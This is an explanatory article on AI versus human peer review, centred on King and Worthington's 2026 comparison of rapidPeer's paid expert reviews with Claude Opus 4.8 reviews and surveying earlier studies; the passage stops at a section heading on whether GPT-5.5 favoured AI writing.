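# The Harvard study of AI peer review and what it means for rapidPeer and human reviewers

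## What peer review does and how rapidPeer works

In peer review, experts read and comment on a research paper by others in their field. Their comments help the authors improve the paper and help a journal editor decide whether to publish it. Since 2019, the Institute for Quantitative Social Science (IQSS), Harvard University's largest social science research centre, has run a service that gives researchers such comments without deciding whether to publish their work. The service, now named rapidPeer, pays outside experts to review drafts that researchers have not yet submitted to a journal.

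In October 2026 the institute's director, Gary King, and its director of data science, Steven Worthington, tested their own service. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared 134 of rapidPeer's human reviews with a language model's reviews of the same papers, and the model's reviews scored higher. Dolan (2026), in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*, defines a language model as an AI system that has learned from vast collections of text to analyse and write language; ChatGPT and Claude are examples. An AI review is a full report on a paper by such a model. How much follows from the result depends on what journals use reviews for and how closely rapidPeer's reviewers resemble those journals rely on.

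### How a paper passes through a journal

Authors send a finished paper to one journal at a time. An editor, usually a working academic, looks at it first and can turn it down immediately, which is called a desk rejection. *The present and future of peer review* (Aczel, Barwich and colleagues, 2025) reports that most journals desk-reject a large portion of their submissions, either because the paper does not suit the journal or because the editor thinks it too weak to be worth a reviewer's time.

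If the paper passes, the editor invites a few experts to review it. Each reviewer (or referee) reads the paper alone and writes a report, usually with a recommendation to accept, revise or reject. The editor doesn't have to follow the recommendation. Aczel and colleagues write that editors in geophysics and computer science mostly make a decision that reflects the reviewers' overall opinion. In psychology and philosophy, practice varies between editors, even at the same journal.

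Editors accept few papers in the first round. A good outcome is an invitation to "revise and resubmit". The authors then revise the paper and return it with a letter that responds to each of the reviewers' points, explaining what they changed or why they disagree. The editor may decide from the revision and letter or ask for another round of reports. Social science journals often bring in new reviewers at this stage. Aczel and colleagues think this does more harm than good, because new reviewers raise new objections and dispute changes that the earlier reviewers requested. After a rejection, the authors start again at another journal.

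Worthington estimated that the first set of reviews takes two months to a year and the whole process takes six months to three years. He gave these estimates to Gottesman and Bernhardt in *Streamlining the Publication Process with the Magaro Peer Pre-Review Program*, an undated IQSS feature.

Journals also differ in whose names they hide. In single-blind review, reviewers know who wrote the paper, but authors do not know who reviewed it. In double-blind review, neither side knows the other. The case for hiding authors' names rests on evidence that reputation sways reviewers. At one computer science conference that Aczel and colleagues describe, reviewers who could see names and affiliations were more likely than double-blind reviewers to recommend papers from famous authors, top universities and top companies. Double-blinding is often hard to achieve because a specialist may already have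 seen the paper at a conference or online.

### Improving papers and selecting papers

*Writing Referee Reports*, a guide for new reviewers, gives two purposes for a report: to help the editor decide whether to publish, and to help the authors improve the paper. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) gives the same two purposes in *Responsibilities in the Submission and Peer-Review Process*, but acknowledges that the actual value of peer review is "widely debated".

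A journal reviewer usually does both jobs in a single document, so they are easy to confuse, but they have different requirements. Advice to authors is useful if they can act on it. They know their own paper better than anyone, so they can discard a mistaken comment after losing some time, and two reviewers who notice different flaws help them more than two who notice the same one. Selection means judging a paper, including its importance, against others competing for the same space. Authors cannot simply ignore a mistaken judgement, and somebody has to be accountable for the judgement made.

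Disagreement between reviewers matters more for selecting papers than for improving them. Aczel and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 45 studies in which the average correlation between two reviewers' ratings of the same manuscript was 0.34, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation. That is a poor basis for selection, because a paper's fate depends heavily on who happened to accept the editor's invitation. *Does Peer Review Identify the Best Papers?*, a simulation study of the publication process, suggests that an active editor can partly remedy this by rejecting some papers before review and not merely counting the reviewers' votes. Reviewers can still help improve a paper when they disagree about its merit, because both can give good advice.

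It is less certain than most academics assume that peer review improves papers. Studies that compare a paper's first public draft with its published version typically find only minor changes, and reviewers often miss major errors. Researchers also don't agree on what a good review is, and Aczel and colleagues point out that there is no common standard for measuring one. Anyone comparing human with AI reviews therefore has to choose a standard first.

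Evidence about which reviews authors find more useful therefore does not settle who should make editorial decisions. rapidPeer makes no publication decisions, so its reviews serve almost entirely to help improve papers.

### The origins of rapidPeer

Academics have long shown drafts to colleagues before submitting them. In an early description of the service, Social Science One, a research programme based at IQSS, presented "peer pre-review" as a formal version of this practice, especially helpful to scholars at smaller institutions or in places with few experts in their field. Worthington similarly said that junior professors often lack the network of people who will read drafts that senior professors have.

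IQSS launched the service in early 2019 as the Peer Pre-Review Program, with money from Alexander and Diviya Magaro. In April 2023 the Weidenbaum Center at Washington University in St. Louis became its first outside partner. Salazar (2023), in *IQSS Welcomes WashU into Magaro Peer Pre-Review Consortium*, expected it to be the first of many. The University of Notre Dame has since joined, and the Rooney Democracy Institute's *RapidPeer* page describes Notre Dame as one of only three universities taking part. The number of papers has also stayed small. King and Worthington's study covers 124 papers from 2019 to 2026, fewer than twenty a year.

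### From submission to report

According to its *Submissions* page, rapidPeer is open to social scientists at the three universities, broadly defined to include researchers in law, history, business and public health. The research must concern human beings as whole organisms, so a study of a particular anatomical system does not qualify. The service accepts papers from professors, postdoctoral researchers, graduate students preparing a job market paper (the paper they show to prospective employers), and recent PhDs with papers from their dissertations.

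Besides finished papers, rapidPeer takes rough drafts, single sections, grant and book proposals, and pre-registration plans, in which researchers set down their hypotheses and methods before they collect any data. Review is especially useful for these plans because a design fault usually can't be fixed by the time a journal reviewer finds it in the finished paper. Taylor Carlson, a political scientist at Washington University, submitted a plan for an expensive study with a new design, and told WashU that the reviewers' suggestions had improved the design before the study went into the field.

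Authors upload a PDF without their names on it. Separately, they give their names and institutions, eight to ten possible reviewers from other universities, and anyone they don't want to review the paper. They can also say what type of journal they have in mind and which sections they most want a reviewer to examine.

The service then finds a reviewer. King and Worthington describe the reviewers as carefully chosen by experts in the field, from institutions other than the authors' own. When Washington University joined, authors could suggest candidates or leave the choice to the associate editors, the academics who handle submissions for the service. Under the present checklist, authors must provide a list of nominees. The service vets the reviewers it uses, but authors evidently have some say in who reviews their work. According to the Rooney Democracy Institute, reviewers come from more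 than 60 institutions around the world.

Reviewers receive a fee, but King and Worthington say only that the service pays "(well)". In 2023, WashU offered the service to its social scientists at cost, typically $500 per submission, with a subsidy for those in economics, sociology and political science. If that covered the whole cost of a submission, the reviewer's fee was at most $500. The service is now free for authors, according to Harvard IQSS's *rapidPeer* page. The service also tells reviewers that if they do a good job, they are likely to get more paid work or the chance to submit a paper of their own.

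rapidPeer asks reviewers to read the entire paper and write a report of at least 1.5 to 2 pages, with constructive suggestions throughout. It discourages them from judging whether the paper suits a particular journal or meets a given standard, although they may suggest where to publish it. The reports cover seven areas, though not all apply to every paper: theory and idea, methods, weaknesses, framing, communication, figures and tables, and sources.

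The service promises a report within 30 days, and in 2023 the average was just under four weeks. Authors then continue without the service, although some return. Kosuke Imai, a professor of government and statistics at Harvard who had used the service five or six times, told Gottesman and Bernhardt that reviewers had sometimes read second and later drafts. On rapidPeer's *About the Journal* page, the service asks authors to acknowledge its help in their papers, as a sign to editors of independent expert review. Editors can learn from the acknowledgement that someone read the draft, but not what that person thought of it, because the service doesn't pass or fail papers.

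### What authors and editors thought of the reviews

The service surveys authors a week after delivering their reviews. Of the 74 who answered, 88 percent rated the quality of their review as high or very high. Their median willingness to recommend the service to other faculty was 10 out of 10. King and Worthington also consulted former editors of major journals, who all told them the reviews were among the best they had seen as editors.

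These ratings are strong but have some limits. Authors who liked their review may have been more willing to fill in the survey, and all of them had some influence over who might write the review. They answered after a week, too early for most to know how a journal would receive the revised paper. The people who run the service also carried out the consultation with editors, which was informal. These limits don't mean the reviews were bad, and the ratings fit what individual users have said. William Nomikos, a political scientist then at Washington University, received two very detailed reviews of a paper on violence against peacekeepers, revised it, and got a revise-and-resubmit decision from *World Politics*, a leading journal in the field. Yuhua Wang, a professor of government at Harvard, was sure that a journal would have rejected one of his papers out of hand without the earlier review.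 But both accounts come from the universities' own publicity, and nobody knows how the papers would have fared without the reviews.

### How the conditions differ from a journal's

Even without the survey, there is a case that rapidPeer gives human reviewers unusually good conditions. Most journals pay reviewers nothing, and Jones (2026), in *AI Article Review 'Better Than Humans at Their Best'*, a report for Times Higher Education, calls rapidPeer's fees atypical in academia. When the website Publons surveyed researchers on why they review, 41 percent said it was part of their job. That sense of duty may be weakening. Publons found that editors needed 1.9 invitations to secure one reviewer in 2013 and 2.4 in 2018. Timothy Rich, a political scientist at Western Kentucky University, gave a much higher figure in QS Insights Magazine's *The Dispatch*. After talking to a number of editors, he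 estimated that finding three reviewers takes 10 to 20 requests, if the editor is lucky. This is one person's impression of one part of academia, but like the Publons figures, it suggests that reviewers are hard to recruit.

An editor in that position takes whoever agrees to review. Rich had received reports from people clearly outside their field, and one report of about three sentences that amounted to refusing to believe the argument. King and Worthington complain of journal reviewers who look for a fatal flaw on the third page so that they can stop reading, or who steer a review towards their own work. rapidPeer can refuse to hire such reviewers again, whereas volunteers lose nothing if a journal stops asking them.

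rapidPeer's minimum review length is close to what a good journal already asks for. In *How long should my review be?*, the Academy of Management asks reviewers for its journals to write one to two pages in general, and more for some papers. rapidPeer has the advantage of being able to enforce its minimum.

The lack of a verdict may matter as much as the money. Stephen Chaudoin, a political scientist at Harvard who began using the service in 2021, told Gottesman and Bernhardt that journal reviewers are understandably more critical because they have to say whether to publish a paper, so they focus on reasons not to. He said reviewers for the service could be more balanced and also say what they liked. He thought the same person would probably have written a different review for a top journal.

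## What earlier comparisons of AI and human reviews had found

Others had compared AI reviews with human ones before King and Worthington. In the blog post *Is AI review better than human review?* (2026), the computational biologist Heng Li counted around 20 papers that evaluate AI reviews, with conflicting results. Journal editors have mostly scored AI reviews higher, and authors have been divided. Scientists who checked reviews point by point found that AI reviewers made more mistakes than the best human reviewers, but also raised more important problems.

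The best-known early study is by Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), who compared comments by the language model GPT-4 with human reviews of thousands of papers. They also asked 308 researchers about the model's comments on their own work, and 57.4 percent found them helpful. Researchers in 2026 tested far stronger models.

### Editors' scores

In *AI as a peer reviewer*, Zancanaro, Giannopoulos and colleagues (2026) compared 77 first-round reports by a cardiology journal's reviewers with 41 reports by language models on the same 40 manuscripts. The journal had accepted half of the manuscripts and rejected the other half. Two investigators rewrote all 118 reports in a single template, removing bullet points, headings and stock openings that might identify the AI reports. Two experienced editors, who did not know which reports came from AI, then scored each one from 0 to 2 on seven criteria.

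The AI reports averaged 13.2 points out of 14, and the human reports 11.4. AI scored higher on focus, balance, suggestions, precision and clarity of the recommendation, while politeness did not differ significantly. The paper lists these five criteria as AI's lead, although its table also shows a significant difference on comprehension of the manuscript, which the paper describes as modest. An average of 13.2 is so near the maximum that the scale could hardly separate a good report from an excellent one. The paper also acknowledges that the editors may have recognised some of the AI reports despite the rewriting.

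Their main measure was whether a report's recommendation agreed with the journal's final decision. AI agreed on 27 of 40 manuscripts (67.5 percent). The majority of human reviewers agreed on 23 of 32 (71.9 percent), excluding manuscripts on which the reviewers tied. Guessing would have been right about half the time. The authors conclude that AI was no worse than the humans, but the study had too few manuscripts to rule out a sizeable gap in either direction. The human reviewers also had an advantage because the journal had their reports when it decided. A journal's decision is also an imperfect standard, because all of the rejected manuscripts have since been published.

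A smaller comparison at the *BMJ*, a general medical journal, had similar results. In *Quality and Comprehensiveness of Peer Reviews of Journal Submissions*, Alahdab, Franco and colleagues had an experienced editor rate 25 AI reviews and 10 human reviews of five submissions on a five-point scale. For identifying strengths and weaknesses, the AI reviews averaged 4.1 and the human reviews 2.7. For comments on writing, tables and figures, the AI reviews averaged 3.7 and the human reviews 1.8. These preliminary results come from one rater and five papers, and the researchers plan to extend the study to 200 papers.

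Other medical researchers were less impressed. In the *Postgraduate Medical Journal*, Rajakumar, Sankaran and colleagues concluded that AI could screen papers for basic errors but lacked insight, critical judgement and awareness of context. In ophthalmology, *Current capabilities of large language models as peer reviewers* tested two older models, ChatGPT 4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and found that they did not firmly recommend accepting or rejecting papers. It advised against using AI for review at all.

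### Authors' opinions

Editors can tell whether a report is clear and thorough, but authors are better placed to tell whether it is right about their paper. The largest survey of authors comes from AAAI-26, a major AI conference that reviewed its submissions between August and November 2025. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how the conference added one AI review to each of the 22,977 papers that went to full review. The AI review carried a clear label and gave no score or recommendation. Each paper also had at least two human reviews, and the AI review did not replace any of them.

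The conference's system examined each paper in five passes, one each for story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It could run code to check the mathematics and search the web for related work. It then drafted a review, checked the draft for unsupported claims and revised it. The whole job took less than a day and cost under a dollar per paper.

Authors and members of the programme committee (the conference's reviewers and the senior researchers who oversee them) returned 5,834 questionnaires, each about a single review. They rated their agreement with statements about the review on a scale from -2 to 2. AI reviews scored better than human reviews on six of nine criteria, with the biggest leads for identifying technical errors (0.67 points), raising points the respondent had not considered (0.61) and suggesting improvements to presentation (0.54). Human reviews scored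 better on the other three, by 0.38 points or less. Respondents thought AI reviews were more likely to overemphasise minor issues, contain technical errors and make unhelpful suggestions.

Authors favoured the AI reviews more strongly than committee members did. Of all respondents, 53.9 percent found the AI reviews useful and 20.2 percent did not. Among committee members, 46.6 percent agreed that the AI review had found problems a human would have struggled to catch, and 49.4 percent agreed that it had missed points a human would probably have caught. The most common complaint in the written comments was that AI judged a paper's novelty and importance poorly. Taking part was voluntary, and authors returned only 575 questionnaires about AI reviews, so the results may overrepresent people with strong views.

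*How do authors want to use AI for review?* (Lemberger, Mastboim and Rechavi, 2026) found the opposite in the life sciences. The researchers approached 408 authors whose papers had gone through Review Commons, a service that, like rapidPeer, reviews papers without deciding whether to publish them. Of these, 109 rated both their human reviews and a report from qed, an AI review tool, on seven qualities. On average, they rated the human reviews as more critical, detailed, constructive, insightful and grounded in evidence. They rated the two about equal on clarity and politeness.

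This was a hard test for the AI tool because authors compared its one report with the combined reports of typically three human reviewers, and they knew which was which. Two of the three researchers who ran the survey had founded qed and so had no obvious reason to want this result, which makes it more credible.

In *To Trust or Not to Trust*, Leblanc and Picek (2026) collected 56 responses from authors at two small computer science venues, where each paper had received an extra AI review. Of these authors, 83.9 percent found the AI review useful and 82.1 percent used at least some of it when revising. But compared with the human reviews, more than half trusted it less and nearly half thought it less useful.

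### Checking reviews point by point

Overall ratings don't show whether a reviewer's criticisms are correct. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours assessing 2,960 separate criticisms of 82 papers in physics, biology, health and related fields. *Nature* and its sister journals, mostly *Nature Communications*, had published the papers along with the original human reviews. Three AI models reviewed the papers as first submitted. The models could read supplementary files and code and search the web, but the researchers blocked the publishers' sites so that the models couldn't look up the published papers or their reviews.

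The scientists first judged whether each criticism was correct. They rated the significance of the correct ones from 0 to 2, and for those with any significance, they judged whether the reviewer had given enough evidence. For each paper they also picked the best and the worst human reviewer. The last column below gives the share of criticisms that were correct, highly significant and well supported.

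| Reviewer | Correct | Significance (0–2) | Enough evidence | Passed all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Worst human reviewer | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

All three models made more mistakes than the best human reviewer, but their correct criticisms tended to be more important. GPT-5.2 scored higher than the best human reviewer on the combined measure, and the other two models did not differ significantly from that reviewer. The scientists also judged the reviews as a whole, and rated GPT-5.2 as good as or better than the best human reviewer in 48.6 percent of cases.

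The percentages don't show how many criticisms each reviewer made. The researchers limited the models to five per paper, whereas human reviews averaged almost nine. Kim and colleagues consider the limit a handicap for AI, but it may also have helped by letting the models leave out weak points. The scientists' ratings include 544 cases in which a criticism by the best human reviewer passed all three tests, compared with 259 for GPT-5.2. An author who wanted as many good criticisms as possible might still have chosen the human.

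In their written comments, the scientists most often complained that the models lacked knowledge of what was normal in a field. GPT-5.2, for example, criticised a particle physics paper for not publishing enough detail for outsiders to reproduce the analysis. The expert replied that the research centre CERN keeps such material internally and doesn't expect authors to release it. The models also often called something missing when it was in the paper. Claude Opus 4.5 faulted a study of air pollution for not correcting a known bias, although the paper described the correction and gave the equation for it. However, the models read the authors' code, which one expert admitted not doing regularly because it takes too long.

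### How much AI reviewers repeat one another

A second review helps most when it finds different flaws, so Kim and colleagues also measured how often reviewers made the same criticism. They counted two criticisms as similar if both found the same fault with the same part of the paper. For example, if one reviewer objected to a figure's missing error bars and another to its colours, the two criticisms would not count as similar.

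The reviews contained 65,704 pairs of criticisms made by different reviewers of the same paper. That was too many to compare by hand, so the researchers used another language model, GPT-5.4. They first tested it on 164 pairs that people had already classified. It classified 92.7 percent of them correctly, and the researchers adjusted the results for its errors.

For two human reviewers, 3.4 percent of the pairs were similar. For a human and an AI reviewer the figure was 5.1 percent, and for two AI reviewers it was 20.9 percent, about six times the human figure. (The paper's introduction gives 3.1 percent for humans and 21.0 percent for AI.)

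These percentages look low because they are shares of all possible pairs of criticisms. If two reviewers make nine criticisms each and agree completely, only nine of the 81 pairs match, or 11 percent. With four criticisms each, four of the 16 pairs match, or 25 percent. Human reviews in the study averaged about nine criticisms and AI reviews about four, so some of the sixfold difference comes from length alone. Measured against these rough maximums, two human reviewers reached a little under a third of the possible agreement, and two AI reviewers more than four fifths. By this measure, AI reviewers repeat one another nearly three times as much as humans do, which is still a large difference, especially since the three models came from three competing companies.

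The effect on authors depends on how many human reviewers AI replaces. On average, 25.8 percent of one human reviewer's criticisms also appeared in another human's review, and 27.1 percent appeared in a single AI review. Replacing one human reviewer with an AI reviewer would therefore hardly reduce the variety of comments. Three AI reviewers together commented on the same parts of the paper as the human reviewers in 83.0 percent of cases, but made only 46.3 percent of the humans' criticisms. An author who received only those three AI reviews would miss the rest.

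No human reviewer had raised 26.0 percent of the AI reviewers' criticisms. The scientists judged 81.8 percent of these correct, about the same as for the rest, though they were somewhat less likely to be highly significant. *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) compared four versions of a Claude-based reviewer with human reviews of 72 graduate students' statistics coursework projects. It found even less overlap, with AI and human reviewers identifying largely different problems. AI caught faulty code and invalid methods that people had often overlooked, while people were better at interpreting the statistics and suggesting how to improve the model.

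### AI as an adviser to human reviewers

If people and AI notice different things, combining them may be better than choosing between them. The strongest evidence on one way of combining them comes from a randomised trial at ICLR 2025, another large AI conference. In *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) describe the system they built, which read each reviewer's report and privately pointed out vague criticisms, questions that the submitted paper already answered and unprofessional remarks. The system did not review the paper itself, and reviewers could ignore its advice.

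The researchers randomly selected about half of the conference's 44,831 reviews for feedback and posted it on 18,946. The system classified most of the other selected reviews as not needing feedback. Reviewers revised 26.6 percent of the reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4 percent in the control group, so the feedback evidently prompted many of the changes. The researchers estimate that reviewers adopted 12,222 of the system's suggestions.

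Two AI researchers then compared 100 of the revised reviews with the originals, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89 percent of the time. That figure applies only to reviewers who had adopted most of the advice. Across everyone selected for feedback, including those who ignored it, reviews grew by 14 words more than in the control group. The conference accepted a slightly higher share of the papers whose reviews had been selected for feedback, but the difference was not statistically significant. The trial used Claude Sonnet 3.5, a model from 2024, and didn't test whether AI could have written a better review by itself.

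### Why the results disagree

The AI systems in these studies differed greatly. The ophthalmology study used models at least a generation older than those in the Nature-family study, where GPT-5.2 did clearly better than Gemini 3.0 Pro. Leblanc and Picek surveyed two venues. At one, 73.3 percent of authors found a review by GPT-4o useful, and at the other, 96.2 percent found a review by GPT-5.2 useful. The newer model probably accounts for some of that difference, but the venues also used different prompts and attracted different authors.

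Prompts can make a large difference to how many errors an AI reviewer catches. Biswas and colleagues tested the AAAI-26 system by planting 783 errors in published papers. The system caught 63.9 percent of them using separate passes, compared with 42.9 percent for a single prompt. Prompts also affect how harsh a review is. Leblanc and Picek found the first trial reviews at one venue too kind, so they told the model to act more like "Reviewer 2", academic slang for a hostile referee. Some authors then found it too strict. At the other venue, a regional workshop, the prompt referred to the standards of top conferences. One author there reported that the human reviewers gave two accepts and a weak accept, while the AI review averaged a weak reject.

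The field also affects how AI and human reviews compare, because a model can check more in some fields than in others. Many papers at an AI conference contain code and equations, while a reviewer of laboratory research may need to know which experiments are feasible and what specialists regard as normal. The human reviewers also varied in experience. AAAI-26 needed over 28,000 committee members, nearly three times as many as the year before, and Biswas and colleagues mention the need to recruit less experienced reviewers as submissions grow. An AI review that is better than one from a less experienced reviewer might not be better than one from a carefully chosen specialist.

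The main difference between the studies was who judged the reviews. An editor who scores a report for balance and precision may not notice that one of its criticisms is false. Authors are more likely to notice, but they may prefer whichever reviewer asks for less work, and in all three author surveys they knew which review came from AI. Outside experts have less at stake and can check each claim, but it took 45 of them to cover 82 papers, and two experts rating the same criticism gave it the same level of significance only 59.9 percent of the time.

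Many researchers avoid this expense by having another language model judge the reviews. Li found only a handful of studies that asked authors or peer reviewers to judge them. Results from Kim and colleagues give the shortcut some support. When they had Claude Opus 4.7 rate individual criticisms, it agreed with the experts about as often as the experts agreed with one another. But judging whether one criticism is correct is a narrower task than judging which of two whole reviews would help an author more, and a model may miss the same problems as the AI reviewer it is judging.

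None of the studies shows what would happen if AI reviews became an ordinary part of journal review. Li points out that the AAAI-26 authors did not have to answer the AI review point by point, the way they would have to answer a journal's reviewers. A long list of minor objections is a small nuisance if authors can skip it, but it could take them days to answer if an editor expects a reply to each one.

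### The case for AI as a supplement

Although their results differed, most of these researchers recommended using AI alongside human reviewers, not in place of them. In June 2026, Scalene (2026), a newsletter on AI and peer review, called this view "ubiquitous". James Zou, a Stanford computer scientist who worked on both the GPT-4 study and the ICLR trial, gave the usual reasons in Stanford HAI's *AI's Growing Role as Scientific Peer Reviewer* (2026). He thought AI was strongest on errors that can be checked, such as a number in a table that doesn't match the text, and weaker on novelty and significance. He wanted people to keep making the final editorial decisions.

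The overlap between AI reviewers is a good reason not to replace a whole panel of people with AI, but a much weaker reason to prefer a human when an author will get only one review. The belief that AI is bad at judging significance needs qualifying, because experts in the Nature-family study rated the models' correct criticisms as more significant than those made by the best human reviewers. However, AAAI-26 respondents complained mainly about AI's ability to recognise a significant discovery, which is different from recognising a significant flaw.

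Authors were most enthusiastic about using AI before submission. In the survey by Lemberger and colleagues, checking one's own manuscript was the most popular of nine possible uses, and respondents had little interest in journals that relied mainly on AI reviews. In Leblanc and Picek's survey, 96.4 percent of respondents said they would use AI to review their own work before submitting it. rapidPeer offers its human reviews at that same stage, but none of these studies had compared AI with reviewers whom a service had selected and paid to review papers before submission. Based on the earlier results, one would have expected AI to do well on thoroughness and technical errors, and human experts to remain competitive on knowledge of the field.

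## The Harvard experiment and its results

By 2026 rapidPeer had seven years of reviews by selected, paid experts, so King and Worthington, who created and operate it, could make the missing comparison between expert and AI reviews. Based on research on older models, they expected AI to win in some areas, some of the time, but it won in every area. They disclosed their roles at rapidPeer as a conflict of interest, but EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026) notes that they added that the findings did not favour the service. Any such bias should have helped the human reviewers.

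### The papers and the human reviews

The study used all 124 eligible submissions to rapidPeer from 2019 to 2026, which avoided any suspicion that the researchers had picked papers to suit one side. Ten of the papers had two reviewers, making 134 human reviews in total. The papers include statistical analyses, mathematical models and purely qualitative studies, though *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review* (Erz, 2026) reports that critics who went through the appendix found little purely qualitative work.

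The comparison is valid only if people wrote the human reviews. King and Worthington believe they did, because many of the reviews are older than ChatGPT, their quality and style didn't change over the years, and the reviewers were accountable for what they wrote. If a few reviewers did get help from AI, that would have made the human and AI reviews more alike and the difference in their results smaller.

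Sending authors' unpublished drafts to commercial AI models raises questions of consent and confidentiality. Erz, who is otherwise critical of the study, credits the researchers for asking an ethics board to review the project and taking steps to keep the papers out of the data that Anthropic and OpenAI use to train future models.

### The matched and tuned conditions

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the AI reviews at its maximum reasoning setting. It reviewed each paper once in each of two conditions, using a single, separate request for each review, so the researchers did not choose the best of several attempts.

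In the matched condition, Claude received the anonymised paper, with its figures and tables, and the same guidelines that rapidPeer gives its human reviewers. It had no web access or other tools. Two differences remained. The human reviewers could also consult supplementary files, which should have helped them, but Claude's training data may have included research that appeared after the authors submitted the paper.

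In the tuned condition, Claude received the same paper with a purpose-built prompt and could search the web, which it did an average of 12.4 times per review. 新智元's *人类审稿被AI一波团灭！哈佛派出最强专家，错误率高达3倍* (2026), a report on the study by a Chinese AI news outlet, compares the prompt to instructions from a strict supervisor. The prompt told Claude to read the text and figures thoroughly, look for earlier research that the authors had missed, and cite only works it had found, with a link to each. It also told Claude to identify which problems affected the whole paper, start with the two or three most important, and leave out pleasantries and padding.

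To avoid coaching the model for the test, King and Worthington wrote the tuned prompt before any judging, kept the judging criteria out of it, and never adjusted it in response to the judges' scores. The matched condition shows how well the model does with instructions meant for people, while the tuned condition is closer to what an author or a journal would use.

### How the AI judge compared the reviews

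The researchers needed a judge that could compare 134 pairs of reviews several times. They used GPT-5.5, from Anthropic's competitor OpenAI, so that no model would judge its own work or that of a closely related model.

GPT-5.5 first identified, from the paper alone, which of the seven review areas applied, since a paper without figures needs no comments on figures. It used the same list for every comparison involving that paper. It then ranked each pair of reviews overall, ranked them again in each area that applied, and rated each review from 0 to 10. For the overall ranking, it received only the two reviews, without their formatting or any indication of who had written them.

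A language model that compares two texts may favour one simply because it comes first. To deal with this, Dolan explains, the researchers ran every comparison twice, once in each order, and counted a win only if GPT-5.5 preferred the same review both times. Under this rule, a judge that always chose the first review would never produce a win. A judge that chose at random would, on average, give a quarter of the pairs to AI and a quarter to the humans, and leave half undecided.

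### The AI judge's overall preference

GPT-5.5 never preferred a human review in both orders. Press reports differ slightly on how often it preferred the AI review, because they describe different tests.

| Test | AI review preferred | Undecided | Human review preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched condition, judge sees only the reviews | 134 | 0 | 0 |
| Tuned condition, judge sees only the reviews | 132 | 2 | 0 |
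| Later check, judge also reads the paper | at least 132 | at most 2 | 0 |

The first two rows come from 字母榜's *陶哲轩尴尬了，哈佛研究显示AI审稿比专家强* (2026), another Chinese news report. Jones's "100 percent" is therefore exactly right for the matched condition, but it is right for the tuned condition only if the two pairs in which GPT-5.5 gave a different verdict when the order changed are excluded. The revised paper excludes them and reports 132 wins in 132 decided pairs. EconoTimes noticed that the paper does not explain why a chart in the same version appears to show 134 of 134, a discrepancy that affects at most two pairs.

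A more serious objection is that a judge that has seen only the reviews can't tell whether a criticism fits the paper, so it might reward a confident review that is wrong. The researchers therefore gave GPT-5.5 the full manuscript as well in a later check, shown in the third row. According to Dolan, the AI review still won at least 132 of the 134 pairs.

The AI reviews won almost every pair, but they could have done so by a small margin each time. The win rate shows how consistently the judge chose them, and the ratings are a better guide to how much better they were in the judge's assessment.

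### Ratings and the seven areas

The tuned AI reviews averaged 8.7 on the scale from 0 to 10, and the human reviews averaged 6.0, according to 新智元. The AI reviews won every comparison on weaknesses, methods and sources, 99 percent of those on figures and tables, and 92 percent each on theory and idea, framing, and communication.

Sources and figures had the largest gaps in ratings. On sources, the human reviews averaged 4.73 and the tuned AI reviews 9.55. Web search accounted for most of this gap, since without it Claude won only 62 percent of the comparisons on sources. This was the one area in which the human experts came close, which makes sense, since specialists know the literature of their field. The tuned condition may overstate Claude's lead on sources, because the prompt told Claude to look for missing research, and a search in 2026 could find work that did not exist when a reviewer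 read the paper in 2019.

On figures and tables, the human reviews averaged 2.95 and the AI reviews 7.57. Many of the human reviews did not mention the figures. It's hard to say how much this harmed the authors, because a reviewer who thought the figures were fine might reasonably have said nothing about them and still received a low rating. However, rapidPeer had asked its reviewers to be comprehensive, so those who skipped the figures did not do all that it had asked.

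AI leads, then, partly because its reviews address more aspects of a paper. Broader coverage explains less of its success on theory and framing, which almost any reviewer has to discuss. AI's advantage also did not depend on the special prompt. In the matched condition, Claude's reviews still averaged more than 8 on both the oldest and the newest papers.

Erz relays the objection that a language model also drew up the seven areas, and that nobody compared them with a list made by people. This matters more for the results in each area than for the overall ranking, where the judge only chose the better review.

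### What the former editors chose

As a human check on GPT-5.5, three former editors of leading journals independently compared the same ten randomly chosen pairs of reviews, shown side by side on a web page. They did not know which review was which, and Turner (2026) reports in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* that they did not know AI had written one review in each pair. This matters because someone who knows that one review is by AI may try to guess which it is and vote for the side they favor.

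The editors preferred the AI review in 26 of 30 judgements, or 87 percent. So small a sample leaves a good deal of uncertainty. A common way to express it is the 95 percent Wilson interval, which gives the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. The method adds about 1.92 to the count on each side, which moves the estimate towards one half:

(26 + 1.92) / (30 + 3.84) = 82.5 percent

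The interval extends 12.2 percentage points in each direction from there, so it runs from about 70 to 95 percent.

Even this range is too narrow, because the formula treats the 30 judgements as independent when they concern only ten pairs of reviews. If one of the ten human reviews was unusually poor, all three editors would probably have voted against it, and the formula would count that one weak review as three pieces of evidence.

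Counting each pair of reviews once gives a more cautious range. 新智元 reports that one editor chose the AI review all ten times, and that the editors agreed with one another 80 percent of the time. If the 80 percent is an average over the three possible pairings of editors, then all three editors must have chosen the AI review in seven pairs, two of the three in two more, and only one in the last. The AI review therefore won nine of the ten pairs by majority vote, and the Wilson interval for that proportion runs from about 60 to 98 percent. The editors' preference for the AI reviews is unlikely to be luck, but its size is uncertain.

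新智元 also emphasizes that the editors agreed with GPT-5.5 more often (87 percent) than with one another. GPT-5.5 chose the AI review whenever it reached a decision, so an editor could agree with it only by choosing the AI review too. The 87 percent is almost certainly the same 26 votes out of 30 for the AI review, so it adds little evidence.

The editors had not read the papers, so they had to take each review's claims on trust. Li therefore doubts that they could judge the scientific depth of the reviews.

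### Whether GPT-5.5 favoured AI writing

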